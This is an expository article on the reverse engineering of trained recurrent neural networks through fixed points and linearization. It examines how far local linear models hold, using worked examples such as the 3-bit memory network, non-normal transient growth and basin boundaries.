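# When local linear explanations of network dynamics mislead about global behavior

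## How fixed points and linear approximations are used to explain a network

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed back onto one another, so its activity at each moment depends on both its current input and its activity a moment before. Such networks suit tasks that unfold over time, such as holding a value in memory, producing a rhythm or reading a sentence word by word. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network produces the right output. It doesn't specify how the network should compute that output, and no one chooses the many individual weights. Neuroscientists also want to know how these networks work because they train them on the same tasks they give to animals and treat them as models of brain circuits.

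One common way to explain how a network works comes from dynamical systems theory. The analyst looks for states in which the network's activity is constant or nearly constant, approximates the network near each one with a linear system, and infers the mechanism from those linear systems. Mathematicians can solve a linear system completely, which is almost never possible for a trained network. But each linear system describes the network only near one state, while people want to explain its overall behavior, such as which memory it ends up in or what happens after a large disturbance. Drawing conclusions about the whole network from these local descriptions requires several assumptions.

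### A network as a rule that moves a point

List the activities of all N units at one moment. The list, x, is the state of the network, and it helps to picture it as a single point in a space with one axis per unit. The network is then a rule for moving that point. In continuous time the usual rule, and the one that Sussillo and Barak analyzed in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), is

dx/dt = −x + J tanh(x) + B u

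Here u is the input, B holds the weights from the input to the units, J holds the weights between the units, and tanh squeezes each unit's activity into the range from −1 to 1 before the other units receive it. The −x term is a leak, which makes a unit that receives nothing decay toward zero.

Many networks run in discrete steps instead, with a rule of the form x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)). The two kinds are close relatives, as a leaky version shows. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 100-unit networks to switch among four rhythms with a rule that, apart from noise and a constant bias, reads

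x(t+1) = (1 − λ) x(t) + λ [J tanh(x(t)) + B u(t)]

where λ is a leak rate that training sets separately for each unit. Subtract x(t) from both sides, and the change per step is λ times the right-hand side of the continuous equation. So the two rules stand still at exactly the same states.

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. It is like a ball at rest, either at the bottom of a bowl or balanced on top of a hill. A slow point is a state where the network moves very slowly, like a ball creeping along a nearly level floor.

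A single unit can show what linearization does. If the unit excites itself with weight 2 and receives no input, its activity x follows dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x), which has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±1.92. A small deviation δ from 0 approximately follows dδ/dt = δ, so it grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. A small deviation from 1.92 shrinks at a rate of about 0.83. These rates, +1 and −0.83, are the slopes of the rule at the two points, and linearization keeps only the slopes. In the linear system at 0 the deviation grows forever, but the actual unit levels off at 1.92 or −1.92. Pollock (2020) makes the same point with another one-variable rule in *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, an introductory tutorial: "Once you move away from it, then the Taylor expansion stops working."

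With many units, the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j describes how a small change in unit j affects the motion of unit i. For the continuous equation, that entry is J_ij (1 − tanh²(x_j)), with a further −1 on the diagonal for the leak. The entry depends on x_j because the network is nonlinear, so the Jacobian differs from state to state. Near a fixed point x*, a small deviation δ obeys dδ/dt ≈ F′(x*) δ, where F now stands for the right-hand side of the continuous equation and F′ for its Jacobian.

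Solving that system means finding the directions along which a deviation grows or shrinks without changing direction. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which sets the rate. In continuous time, a deviation decays if the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grows if it is positive. In discrete time, it decays if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below one and grows if it is above one. An eigenvalue of 0.95 therefore means slow decay in discrete time but growth in continuous time, so readers need to check which convention a paper uses. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state spiral.

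Sussillo and Barak illustrate the different kinds of fixed point with two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The fixed points of this system are (1, ½), (−1, −½) and the origin. At the first two, both eigenvalues are −1, so small deviations die out in every direction. The origin is a saddle, with eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37, so small deviations grow along one line and die out along another.

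Stable fixed points are the simplest attractors, an attractor being a state or set of states to which the network returns after small disturbances. All the starting states that end at a given attractor make up its basin of attraction, the way all the rain that falls in one valley drains into one lake. The watershed between two basins is the separatrix, and a saddle typically sits on it like the pass on the ridge. An attractor can also be a loop. A limit cycle is an isolated closed loop of states that the network repeats periodically, a racetrack rather than a parking space. (Here the landscape picture gives out, since nothing can roll downhill all the way round a loop.)

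*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem to justify linearizing around fixed points. According to the theorem, motion near a fixed point has the same qualitative shape as motion in the linear system there, provided no eigenvalue lies exactly on the boundary between growth and decay. The theorem guarantees that this holds in some neighborhood of the fixed point but does not give the neighborhood's size.

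### The search for fixed and slow points

Finding stable fixed points takes no special method: run the network and see where it stops. Running it backward in time finds the points that repel in every direction. Saddles escape both searches, because a state near a saddle generally leaves it whichever way time runs. Sussillo and Barak got around this with an auxiliary function,

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

F(x) is the velocity of the state (in discrete time, the difference between the next state and the present one), so q is half the squared speed. It is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else. Attractors and saddles are therefore both minima of q, and an ordinary optimization routine can find either. Sussillo and Barak started several minimizations in the two-variable system from states on trajectories that had passed close to the origin, and two of the minimizations ended at the saddle.

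The whole procedure goes as follows.

1. Hold the input constant. For a network whose inputs are brief pulses, Sussillo and Barak set it to zero. For a network that turned a steady input level into a sine wave of matching frequency, they kept the level on, and the fixed points they found did not exist without it.
2. Run the trained network on its task and draw a random sample of the states it passes through.
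3. Minimize q from each sampled state. The function has many pits and a minimization finds only one, so the number and spread of the starts matter.
4. Keep the end states with low q. If q is down at the numerical tolerance of the optimizer, the state counts as a fixed point. A minimum with a larger q marks a place where the motion is slowest for its surroundings without stopping. An analyst who wants slow points in general picks a cutoff and keeps whatever falls below it.
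5. Compute the Jacobian at each state kept and find its eigenvalues and their directions. This sorts the points into attractors and saddles, and shows which way each saddle repels.
6. Start the network slightly off each unstable point, along the unstable directions, and record where it goes.

The last step runs the full network, not the linear model. Researchers therefore learn which saddle leads to which attractor from simulation, although accounts of the method tend to emphasize the linear algebra.

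Sussillo and Barak also state when a point is fit for linearizing. Around a candidate x* the velocity expands as

F(x* + δ) = F(x*) + F′(x*) δ + ½ δ F″(x*) δ + …

and they ask that the linear term, the one with F′, be larger than the constant before it and the quadratic term after it. At a fixed point the constant is zero, which leaves only the quadratic term to worry about, and that term fades as δ shrinks. At a slow point the deviation has to be large enough for the linear term to beat the constant and small enough for it to beat the quadratic one, so the usable region is a ring around the point. The search itself looks at the constant only. Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that q covers just part of their two conditions and leave a more elaborate function to later work.

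The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces the practice of treating a trained recurrent network as a dynamical system to Sussillo and Barak, and restates their procedure unchanged. Researchers still use the procedure, but their settings vary considerably. Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025), in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, studied networks that had to remember a stimulus across a delay. They collected about 1,000 candidate points per delay period, kept the 100 slowest and examined the largest eigenvalue at each. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues started from more than 25,000 states of networks that sort spoken-style commands into seven types, and accepted any state with q below 10⁻⁸. For the 3-bit memory network described below, Sussillo and Barak set the optimizer's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰.

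The largest recent application is Hannagan's (2026) analysis, in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, of a 4,096-neuron Continuous Thought Machine that classifies photographs. This recurrent network processes each image for 50 internal steps while updating a running memory. Because the memory changes at every step, the network has no single rule to analyze, so Hannagan froze the memory and the recent history at a given step and iterated the resulting rule. The iteration converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. At every fixed point, all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian had magnitudes below one, and the median of the largest was 0.15. Even so, the same Jacobians stretched some deviations by a median factor of 3.2 in a single step. This can happen because eigenvalues describe a linear system's long-run behavior, and a deviation that eventually dies out can grow first.

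### The 3-bit memory network

The method became well known through the example of a network that acts as a small memory device. The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally sends a brief pulse of +1 or −1 and is otherwise silent. Each output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse from its matching input and ignore the other two inputs. Each output has two possible values, so there are 2³ = 8 possible memories.

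Sussillo and Barak trained a randomly connected network of 1,000 units on this task. Their training algorithm, FORCE, changed only the output weights, but this also changed the network's internal dynamics because the outputs fed back into it. They then drove the trained network through all 24 transitions that flip a single bit, drew 600 states at random from those trajectories, and minimized q starting from each one with the input switched off.

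The 600 searches ended at 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one per memory, and they lie roughly at the corners of a cube when plotted along the three main directions of activity. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. The remaining two have four unstable directions each.

These fixed points explain how the network works. Each memory is an attractor, so it persists through noise and between pulses. A flip happens when a pulse pushes the state across the boundary between two basins, and a saddle sits on that boundary. The saddle's 999 stable directions draw in states from a large region, and its one unstable direction sends them to one memory or the other. When Sussillo and Barak started the network slightly to either side of a saddle, it settled into a memory state. Nobody designed this mechanism. The cube has 12 edges but the network has 16 of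 these saddles, and some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. Older, hand-built memory networks don't have these extra saddles.

To test whether the saddles play a role in transitions between memories, Sussillo and Barak studied the transition from the memory (−1, −1, −1) to the memory (1, −1, −1), raising the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. Weak pulses left the network in its old memory. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle before it fell back, and pulses beyond a certain size moved it to the new memory. This is good evidence, from an intervention rather than just the positions of the points, that the saddle lies on the boundary between those two memories. However, the experiment covers only one of the 24 transitions, and the pulses that brought the state nearest to the saddle were of intermediate size, smaller than those the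 network receives in its task.

The result has held up across many networks. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on the same task, with four architectures, two activation functions and a range of sizes. A representative network had eight stable fixed points, and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions. To compare the networks, they started the state near each fixed point 100 times and recorded which fixed point it reached. The resulting maps of which fixed points lead to which were very similar across architectures, more so than the geometry of the activity. The comparison left out networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, fewer than 10% of the total.

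### From local facts to global behavior: six premises

The explanation of the 3-bit network covers its whole state space, both at the memories and between them, and people naturally extend it to stronger pulses or a slightly altered network. The search produced 26 points and a linear system at each. Inferring the explanation from these requires six assumptions.

1. *The linear model holds over the region the network visits.* The Hartman–Grobman theorem promises a neighborhood of unknown size, and a network at work may travel a long way from any fixed point. In the sine-wave network the state circles its fixed point at a distance and never settles there. How far out does the linear model still give the right motion, and how would an analyst measure that?

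2. *The linear model tells where large perturbations end.* An eigenvalue at an attractor describes the return from a small push. Analysts often read it as a measure of robustness in general: Abulikemu and colleagues take smaller eigenvalues at the slow points of their networks as a sign of more stable memory, and build on this an account of unstable memory in schizophrenia. After a large push the outcome depends on which basin the state has landed in. The question is how much the eigenvalues at the bottom of a basin reveal about where its edge lies.

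3. *The input and the weights stay within one regime.* Every list of fixed points belongs to one setting of both. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, started from 64-unit networks with the familiar eight stable points and moved the weights in small steps chosen to preserve the output; along one such walk the eight points disappeared while the network went on solving the task. What range of inputs and weights does a given picture cover, and what happens at the edge of that range?

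4. *Slow points act like fixed points.* Maheswaranathan and colleagues use "fixed point" for both, as long as the motion is very slow on the time scale of the task. Sussillo and Barak include the constant term F(x*) in their linear systems for correctness but found it negligible in practice. A drift that is negligible over one trial may add up over a longer one, so the premise needs a time span attached to it, and a reason for the cutoff.

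5. *The list of points is complete.* Six hundred starts gave 26 points. Would 6,000 have given more? The starts come from normal operation, which is sensible if one wants the points that matter to the task, but it concentrates the search on places the network already goes. An explanation that says "these two memories share this boundary" assumes that no further attractor lies between them.

6. *The network uses the points found, under inputs that stand still.* Finding a fixed point shows that the network has it. Sussillo and Barak saw "no obvious utility" in their two points with four unstable directions. The command-sorting networks of Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues had between three and five stable points for seven types of command, so the points cannot stand for the types one by one; moreover, the search ran with the input at zero, whereas a sentence delivers a new word at every step.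 *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, which analyzes networks trained on many tasks, likewise holds the input constant within each task period for most of its analysis. In Hannagan's image classifier the fixed point itself moves at every step, and the state trails it: its average distance is 5.9 from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. What, then, does a map of resting places explain about a network that rarely gets to rest?

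## How far from a fixed point a linear approximation holds

The Hartman–Grobman theorem, the usual justification for linearizing a network, covers only the shape of the motion near a fixed point. The network determines whether the linear system also gives the right speeds, and how far from the fixed point it does so.

### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees

Take a system dx/dt = F(x), where F has continuous first derivatives, and let A be its Jacobian at a fixed point x*. The theorem requires that no eigenvalue of A has a real part of zero. (For a network that runs in discrete steps, no eigenvalue may have a magnitude of exactly one.) Under that condition there is some neighborhood U of x*, and a continuous, reversible change of coordinates h, such that

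h(x(t)) = e^(At) h(x(0))

for as long as the state stays inside U. The factor e^(At) carries a deviation forward by a time t in the linear system. Imagine the trajectories of the linear system drawn on a rubber sheet. According to the theorem, someone could stretch and bend the sheet, without tearing or folding it, until the drawing matched the network's own trajectories near x*.

Stretching the coordinates preserves which trajectories approach the point and which leave it, but it doesn't preserve speeds. In *Global linearization without hyperbolicity*, Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) prove that when the fixed point is stable, a change of coordinates can turn the motion in its whole basin of attraction into that of any stable linear system of the same dimension. The same network therefore matches both dy/dt = −y and dy/dt = −100y. Earlier results, recounted in *Global linearization and fiber bundle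 structure of invariant manifolds* (2017), had already extended linearization to the whole basin for exponentially attracting fixed points and for attracting periodic orbits.

Kvalheim and Sontag give a linear description of an entire basin by changing coordinates. They place a closed shell around the fixed point that every trajectory in the basin crosses once. In the new coordinates, a state that takes time τ to reach the shell lies at distance e^τ from the origin, with τ negative for states already inside. Because the coordinates consist of the nonlinear system's travel times, writing them down requires already knowing what the network does.

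So the Taylor expansion, not the theorem, justifies reading the eigenvalues in a fixed-point analysis as rates. The linear rates become exact as the deviation from the fixed point approaches zero.

The theorem doesn't give the size of U, but it implies a limit. If no eigenvalue has a zero real part, the linear system has exactly one fixed point and no closed loops, so U cannot contain a second fixed point or a limit cycle. In the 3-bit memory network, which has 26 fixed points, each point's neighborhood must exclude the other 25.

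Choosing a better linear system doesn't remove this limit. Haller and Kaszás (2024) point out in *Data-Driven Linearization of Dynamical Systems* that no linear system can have several isolated steady states. If two states are steady under a linear rule, so is every state on the line through them. Likewise, enlarging or shrinking a closed loop gives another closed loop, so loops come in continuous families. Adding coordinates doesn't help either. *Linearizability of flows by embeddings* (2023) proves that no continuous embedding makes a system linear if its state space is connected and it has a compact attractor that doesn't attract every state. Any network that stores two memories as two stable fixed points is such a system.

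### Where the linear term stops dominating

Sussillo and Barak's two conditions for linearizing can be written as inequalities. With F the velocity and δ the deviation from a candidate point x*, the linear term has to outweigh both the constant term and the quadratic one:

|F′(x*) δ| > |F(x*)|

|F′(x*) δ| > |½ δ F″(x*) δ|

At a fixed point, the second condition sets the range.

A system with one variable shows what the second condition does and doesn't deliver. Let

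dx/dt = x − x³

which has stable fixed points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. Write x = 1 + d, so that d is the deviation from the fixed point at 1. Expanding the cube gives

dd/dt = −2d − 3d² − d³

The system dx/dt = x − x³ has a stable fixed point at x = 1, with eigenvalue −2. In terms of the displacement d = x − 1, the system is dd/dt = −2d − 3d² − d³. The quadratic term is as large as the linear one at a distance of 2/3 from the fixed point, and the basin of attraction ends at d = −1, the unstable fixed point x = 0. The linear model, dd/dt = −2d, predicts a return from any distance.

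| Deviation d | Actual velocity | Velocity in the linear model | Where the state really ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | −2.96 | −1.33 | back at x = 1 |
| −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | back at x = 1 |
| −0.33 | 0.37 | 0.67 | back at x = 1 |
| −0.67 | 0.30 | 1.33 | back at x = 1 |
| −1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | stays at x = 0 |
| −1.50 | −0.38 | 3.00 | goes to x = −1 |

At the distance where the two terms are equal, the linear model overstates the speed of return more than fourfold on one side of the fixed point and understates it by more than half on the other. The inequality gives only the distance at which the linear term stops being the largest. For the velocity to be accurate within 10%, the deviation has to stay below about 0.07, a tenth of that distance.

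For this system, the linearizing coordinate guaranteed by the theory is y = ½(1 − 1/x²), which obeys dy/dt = −2y exactly for every positive x. Near x = 1 it is almost equal to d. Toward the edge of the basin it goes to minus infinity, and at x = 0.01 it is already about −5,000. Haller and Kaszás show that, in general, at least one of the coordinates in which the motion is linear must blow up near a basin boundary. The blow-up corresponds to a real delay. Because the system moves slowly near the unstable point, it takes 5.3 units of time to get from x = 0.01 to 0.9, while the linear model takes 1.1.

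The second inequality can hold even when the linear model is wrong. In the same system, a deviation d from the unstable point at 0 follows dd/dt = d − d³, which has no quadratic term. The inequality therefore holds at every distance, but the linear model predicts endless growth, while the real state settles at 1 or −1. This case also arises in neural networks. The quadratic term of a tanh unit vanishes when its activity is zero, so a tanh network without constant biases has no quadratic term at the origin, and its lowest-order nonlinear terms are cubic.

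Another weakness is that the inequalities compare total lengths, summed over all directions. Along a single direction with eigenvalue λ and quadratic coefficient b, the linear term is larger than the quadratic term only within a distance of |λ/b|. Directions with eigenvalues near zero, which are the ones in which a network can hold a memory, therefore have the shortest linear range. If most of a deviation lies along quickly decaying directions, the total can look linear even though the part along the slow direction is outside its linear range.

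At a slow point, the linear term must also exceed the leftover speed c along the same direction. With eigenvalue λ and curvature coefficient b, the linear term is the largest only at distances between c/|λ| and |λ/b|, and this range exists only if c|b| is smaller than λ². For λ = 0.1 and b = 1, a leftover speed of 0.001 gives a usable range from 0.01 to 0.1, while a speed above 0.01 gives none. A cutoff on speed alone cannot guarantee a usable range, because the permissible speed depends on the eigenvalue and the curvature.

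A simpler check accounts for all the higher-order terms at once and needs no second derivatives. Because the analyst has the full network, they can compute the true velocity at any visited state x* + δ and compare it, direction by direction, with the linear approximation F(x*) + F′(x*)δ.

### Deviations that grow before they decay

Eigenvalues can mislead even where the linear model is exact. Suppose the Jacobian at a fixed point is

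A = [[−1, 10], [0, −2]]

with each inner bracket giving one row. Its eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so every deviation eventually dies out. Now push the state by one unit along the second axis. The second coordinate decays as e^(−2t), and while it lasts it drives the first one, which follows

x₁(t) = 10 (e^(−t) − e^(−2t))

This rises to 2.5 at t = ln 2, about 0.69, before it falls. Someone who knew only the eigenvalues would expect the deviation to shrink from the start.

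The growth occurs because the eigenvectors, the directions that belong to the two eigenvalues, are nearly parallel. They are (1, 0) and (−10, 1), and the lines along them are less than six degrees apart. The push (0, 1) is the sum of ten times the first eigenvector and one times the second, two long vectors that nearly cancel. The second shrinks faster than the first, so they cancel less and the deviation grows for a while. This matrix is non-normal, meaning that it lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. With a normal Jacobian, no such cancellation is possible, and every deviation from a stable point shrinks steadily.

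There is no reason to expect a trained network's Jacobian to be normal. The weight from one unit to another generally differs from the weight in the opposite direction. Even with symmetric weights, the factor 1 − tanh²(x_j) scales each column of the Jacobian differently. For example, the Jacobians of Hannagan's image classifier stretched some deviations threefold in a single step, even though their eigenvalues were well below one.

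*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) allows for non-normality in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. It computes two vectors for each eigenvalue. The right eigenvector is the direction in which the deviation persists, and the left eigenvector determines how strongly a given input excites that pattern. In a normal system the two coincide. In the example above, the left eigenvector for the eigenvalue −1 is (1, 10), so a push along the second axis excites the slow pattern ten times as strongly as an equal push along the first. The fastest possible initial growth rate is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. For this matrix, it is 3.5 per unit of time.

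Transient growth becomes a problem for local explanations when it carries the state out of the linear region. Add one quadratic term to the example:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁² + 10x₂
dx₂/dt = −2x₂

The Jacobian at the origin is still A, but there is now a saddle at (1, 0). A push along the first axis has to exceed 1 before the state fails to return. Along the second axis, a push of size ε leads to

x₁ = ωs tan(ω(1 − s)), with s = e^(−t) and ω = √(10ε)

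and the state returns only if ω is below π/2, which means that ε is below π²/40, or about 0.25. For a push of that size the linear model predicts a harmless excursion to 0.62 and a return. (Beyond it, x₁ grows without limit, because this toy system has nothing to stop it. A real network would end at some other attractor.)

At the moment of the push, x₁ and the quadratic term are both zero, so Sussillo and Barak's second inequality holds by the widest possible margin. Linear growth then takes the state to where the inequality fails, so the analyst has to check it along the whole path, not just at the starting state. A robustness test with random pushes can also easily miss the sensitive direction, because in a network of several hundred units a random push has only a small component along any one direction.

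### Measured errors in trained networks

Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network is a demanding test of the linear approximation because its state stays far from any fixed point. The network had 200 units and 51 input levels, one for each target frequency. At each level, Sussillo and Barak found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state traced. The four slowest rhythms also had a second fixed point outside the loop, which they set aside. Every central point had 198 stable directions and two unstable ones, along which the linear system spirals outward. The imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues, which gives the rate of rotation, closely matched the target frequency at all 51 levels. Along all 51 trajectories, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term.

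This is good evidence that a linear model can give the right frequency far from its fixed point. It doesn't follow that the model describes the oscillation. A standard model of oscillation around an unstable point, written in terms of the distance r from the point and the angle θ, shows the difference:

dr/dt = μr − cr³
dθ/dt = ω + br²

Linearizing at the center keeps only μ and ω, and the linear state spirals outward forever, turning at the rate ω. If c is positive, the full system settles on a loop of radius √(μ/c), where it turns at the rate ω + bμ/c. The linear frequency is accurate when bμ/c is small, for instance because the center is only slightly unstable, as Sussillo and Barak describe theirs. The radius depends on c, which the linear system doesn't contain. If c is negative, there is no loop, although the eigenvalues are the same.

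A stricter test is to replace the network with its linear approximations and see whether the replacement can perform the same task. Sussillo and Barak did this for a 100-unit network that receives pulses of varying size at random times and has to report the average of the last two. The network's states settle onto a sheet of slow points, and the position on the sheet stores two numbers. At each moment, the replacement followed the linear system at the nearest of 2,000 slow points. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to store its value and move the previous value into the slot for the second most recent pulse. Over many random pulses and starting states, the mean squared difference between network and replacement was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the old one.

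Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.08 for storing and 0.27 for moving, for pulses between roughly −1 and 1, so storing worked well but moving worked only roughly. The test covered a single pulse at a time, so it doesn't show how the errors would build up over a long series. The replacement switches among 2,000 linear systems using a nonlinear rule, so it isn't linear as a whole.

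In the sentiment networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 approximate fixed points arranged along a curve. At each word, they started from the network's true state and predicted the next state with the linear system at the nearest fixed point. The length of the error was around 10% of the length of the true next state. When they ran the linear dynamics for many steps without correction, these small errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged. The linearized network also classified reviews much less accurately than the original.

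A linear model trained directly on the reviews came within about 3% of the network's accuracy, so a good linear solution exists, but linearizing the trained network doesn't find it. Part of the reason may be the network's long memory. The slowest pattern in these networks lasts for about 1,000 words, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.999, and the average review has about 175 words. With that eigenvalue, a constant error of size e at each word adds up to about 160e by the end of a review. If the errors point randomly forward and backward, the total is still about 12e. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, it could never exceed 2e. The linear model retains errors for as long as it retains evidence, so networks that integrate over long periods are especially poor candidates for linear models that run without correction.

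The 10% figure should also be compared with a baseline, because it divides the error by the length of the whole state, most of which carries over from one word to the next. If the state typically moves by a tenth of its length with each word, a model that predicts no movement would also score 10%. Dividing by the size of the movement instead would make the test much harder to pass.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, encountered the same accumulation of error. Linear models built at the fixed points of ordinary trained networks diverged when run forward, so the researchers scored this standard method one step ahead, giving it the true state each time. They then trained the network to be easy to linearize.

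The method trains an ordinary recurrent network together with a switching linear model. The linear model uses the recurrent network's own Jacobians, along with a small auxiliary network that takes the current state and outputs a point to linearize around. Training penalizes both systems' errors on the task, any movement of the recurrent network at the chosen points, and any gap between the states of the two systems. After training, the linear model can run on its own for a whole trial.

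The co-trained linear model fit much better than the standard method. On a 3-bit memory task with 100 units, the standard method had a mean relative error of 0.290 ± 0.021 when predicting one step ahead, while the co-trained model had an error of 0.036 ± 0.004 when running unaided for entire trials of 25 steps. On a task in which a 128-unit network had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other, Smith and colleagues report errors of 0.3854 ± 0.0378 for the standard method and 0.0091 ± 0.0004 for theirs. The ± values are standard deviations over ten trainings. The comparison gave the standard method an advantage, because it started afresh at every step.

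An error of 29% in a single step is surprising for a task that served as the model case of fixed-point analysis, but the inputs may explain much of it. Sussillo and Barak used occasional pulses, so the network had time to settle between them. In this version, each channel was equally likely to carry +1, −1 or nothing at every step. All three carried nothing on only one step in 27, so the network had little chance to come near its fixed points.

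For the 3-bit task, we can learn little about the original networks from the better figures, because co-training changed the solution and the accurate linear model describes a network with a different mechanism. The ordinary network had the familiar stable corners and saddles. The co-trained one had eight marginally stable points, with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1, and further marginally stable points where the saddles had been. When Smith and colleagues started co-training from the weights of an already trained ordinary network, its saddles were also replaced by this marginally stable arrangement.

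On the adding task, two networks had nearly the same fixed points, but linear systems reproduced one with an error of 39% per step and the other with an error of 1% over a whole trial. Some of the gap may come from the choice of linearization points, since the standard method takes the nearest one. Even so, finding the expected fixed points and eigenvalues is not evidence that the linear systems at those points track the network's motion.

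One linear system is sometimes enough. Smith and colleagues put their co-trained pair inside a model that infers dynamics from recorded brain activity, and fitted it to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements under 108 conditions. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every moment of every trial. Training had pushed the network toward linearity, but its fixed points resembled those of a model without co-training. The first premise seems to hold for these recordings across all the states the fitted network visited.

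### Curved surfaces that continue the linear directions

The flat directions of a linear model are tangent to curved surfaces that the full network follows, and an analyst can use those surfaces instead. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) do this with spectral submanifolds in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*. The definition starts with a group of eigenvalues at a fixed point, usually the slowest, whose eigenvectors span a flat space E. The spectral submanifold belonging to E is the smoothest invariant surface tangent to E at the fixed point, where "invariant" means that a state that starts on the surface stays on it.

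The word "smoothest" is needed because many invariant surfaces can be tangent to E. If x decays at rate 1 and y at rate 2.5, with no coupling, every curve y = C|x|^2.5 is invariant and tangent to the x-axis at the origin. Only the x-axis itself, with C = 0, has derivatives of every order there.

Now add a nonlinear coupling:

dx/dt = −x
dy/dt = −2.5y + x²

The linear model places the slow motion on the x-axis. To find the actual curve, we can substitute y = kx². Along this curve, dy/dt equals −2kx², while the second equation gives −2.5kx² + x². These agree if k = 2, so the slow motion follows the parabola y = 2x², and at x = 1 the linear model is off by 2. For larger networks the calculation is the same in principle, but the polynomial has more terms and each order requires solving a set of linear equations.

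If y decayed at rate 2, twice the rate of x, the condition on k would be −2k = −2k + 1, which has no solution. The existence theorem excludes such coincidences, called resonances. At a stable point, no sum of two to m eigenvalues from the chosen group, repeats allowed, may equal an eigenvalue outside it. Here m is the fastest decay rate outside the group divided by the slowest one inside, rounded down. Unstable points need a stricter condition that involves all the eigenvalues.

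Marraffa and colleagues applied the method to a 100-unit sine-wave network different from Sussillo and Barak's. With constant input, the network has an unstable fixed point from which activity spirals outward along one pair of directions. They fitted a curved two-dimensional surface tangent to those directions, then fitted two sixth-order polynomial equations, with at most 56 coefficients in total, to the dynamics on the surface. These equations have a limit cycle that attracts nearby states. For a target frequency of 1.9 Hz, the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz.

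A linear model could already supply the frequency. The reduced model adds the size of the loop and its stability. States near the fixed point move outward to the loop, states beyond the loop move inward to it, and states on the loop stay there. No adjustment to the linear model could give the loop a definite size and make it stable. If an analyst forced the growth rate to zero so that the spiral closed, the model would have a loop of every size, and a small push would move the state permanently from one loop to another. Haller and Kaszás warn against fitting linear models to limit cycles because all but one of the resulting loops are spurious.

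The agreement between 1.92 and 1.91 Hz is weaker evidence than a prediction from the weights alone would be, because Marraffa and colleagues obtained the surface and its equations by fitting polynomials to simulated runs that already included oscillations. On test runs, the network's states lay close to the fitted surface, with a mean error of about 0.02, but the mean error of the reconstructed trajectories was about 0.5. The trajectory error was only about 0.03 in a decision-making network that they analyzed the same way. Timing may account for some of the 0.5 error, because two oscillations that differ by 0.01 Hz drift half a cycle apart in 50 seconds. The reduced model seems reliable for the shape and frequency of the oscillation, but less so for its phase at a given moment.

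Higher-order terms extend the range of a local model, but that range is still limited. The Taylor series of tanh around zero converges only for inputs smaller than π/2 (about 1.57) in magnitude, however many terms one adds. Fitting polynomials to data avoids this limit, but the quality of the fit depends on the range of states in the data. The surface also describes only states that the network draws onto it. A large enough perturbation can move the state into the basin of a different attractor, and neither the eigenvalues at the fixed point nor a polynomial fitted to ordinary runs necessarily shows where that basin begins.

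## Which attractor a large perturbation leads to

The outcome of a large push depends on where the basin of attraction ends, and the eigenvalues at the attractor contain no information about that. Take

dx/dt = −x + x²/a

with a positive constant a. This system has a stable fixed point at 0 and an unstable one at a, so the state fails to return from any push beyond a. The eigenvalue is −1 at the stable point and +1 at the unstable one, whatever a is. A basin that ends at 0.1 and a basin that ends at 1,000 give the same two linear systems.

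### A curved boundary in two dimensions

With two variables, the boundary also has a shape. Let

dx/dt = s − s³ − 2ky²
dy/dt = −y

where s is short for x − ky² and k is a positive constant. There are attractors at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a saddle at the origin. Working out the rate of change of s gives ds/dt = s − s³, so s never changes sign. States with positive s end at the right-hand attractor, and states with negative s end at the left-hand one. The separatrix is therefore the parabola x = ky². On paper, it touches the origin and opens to the right, so that it wraps around the right-hand attractor.

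Suppose the state rests at the right-hand attractor and we want to switch it to the left-hand one. A push straight toward the target must exceed 1, because it crosses the parabola at the origin. For k = 2, however, the nearest points on the parabola are (0.75, ±0.61), only 0.66 away, so the shortest push that reaches it points 68 degrees away from the target. A push of 0.8 switches the state in either of those directions but not straight toward the target.

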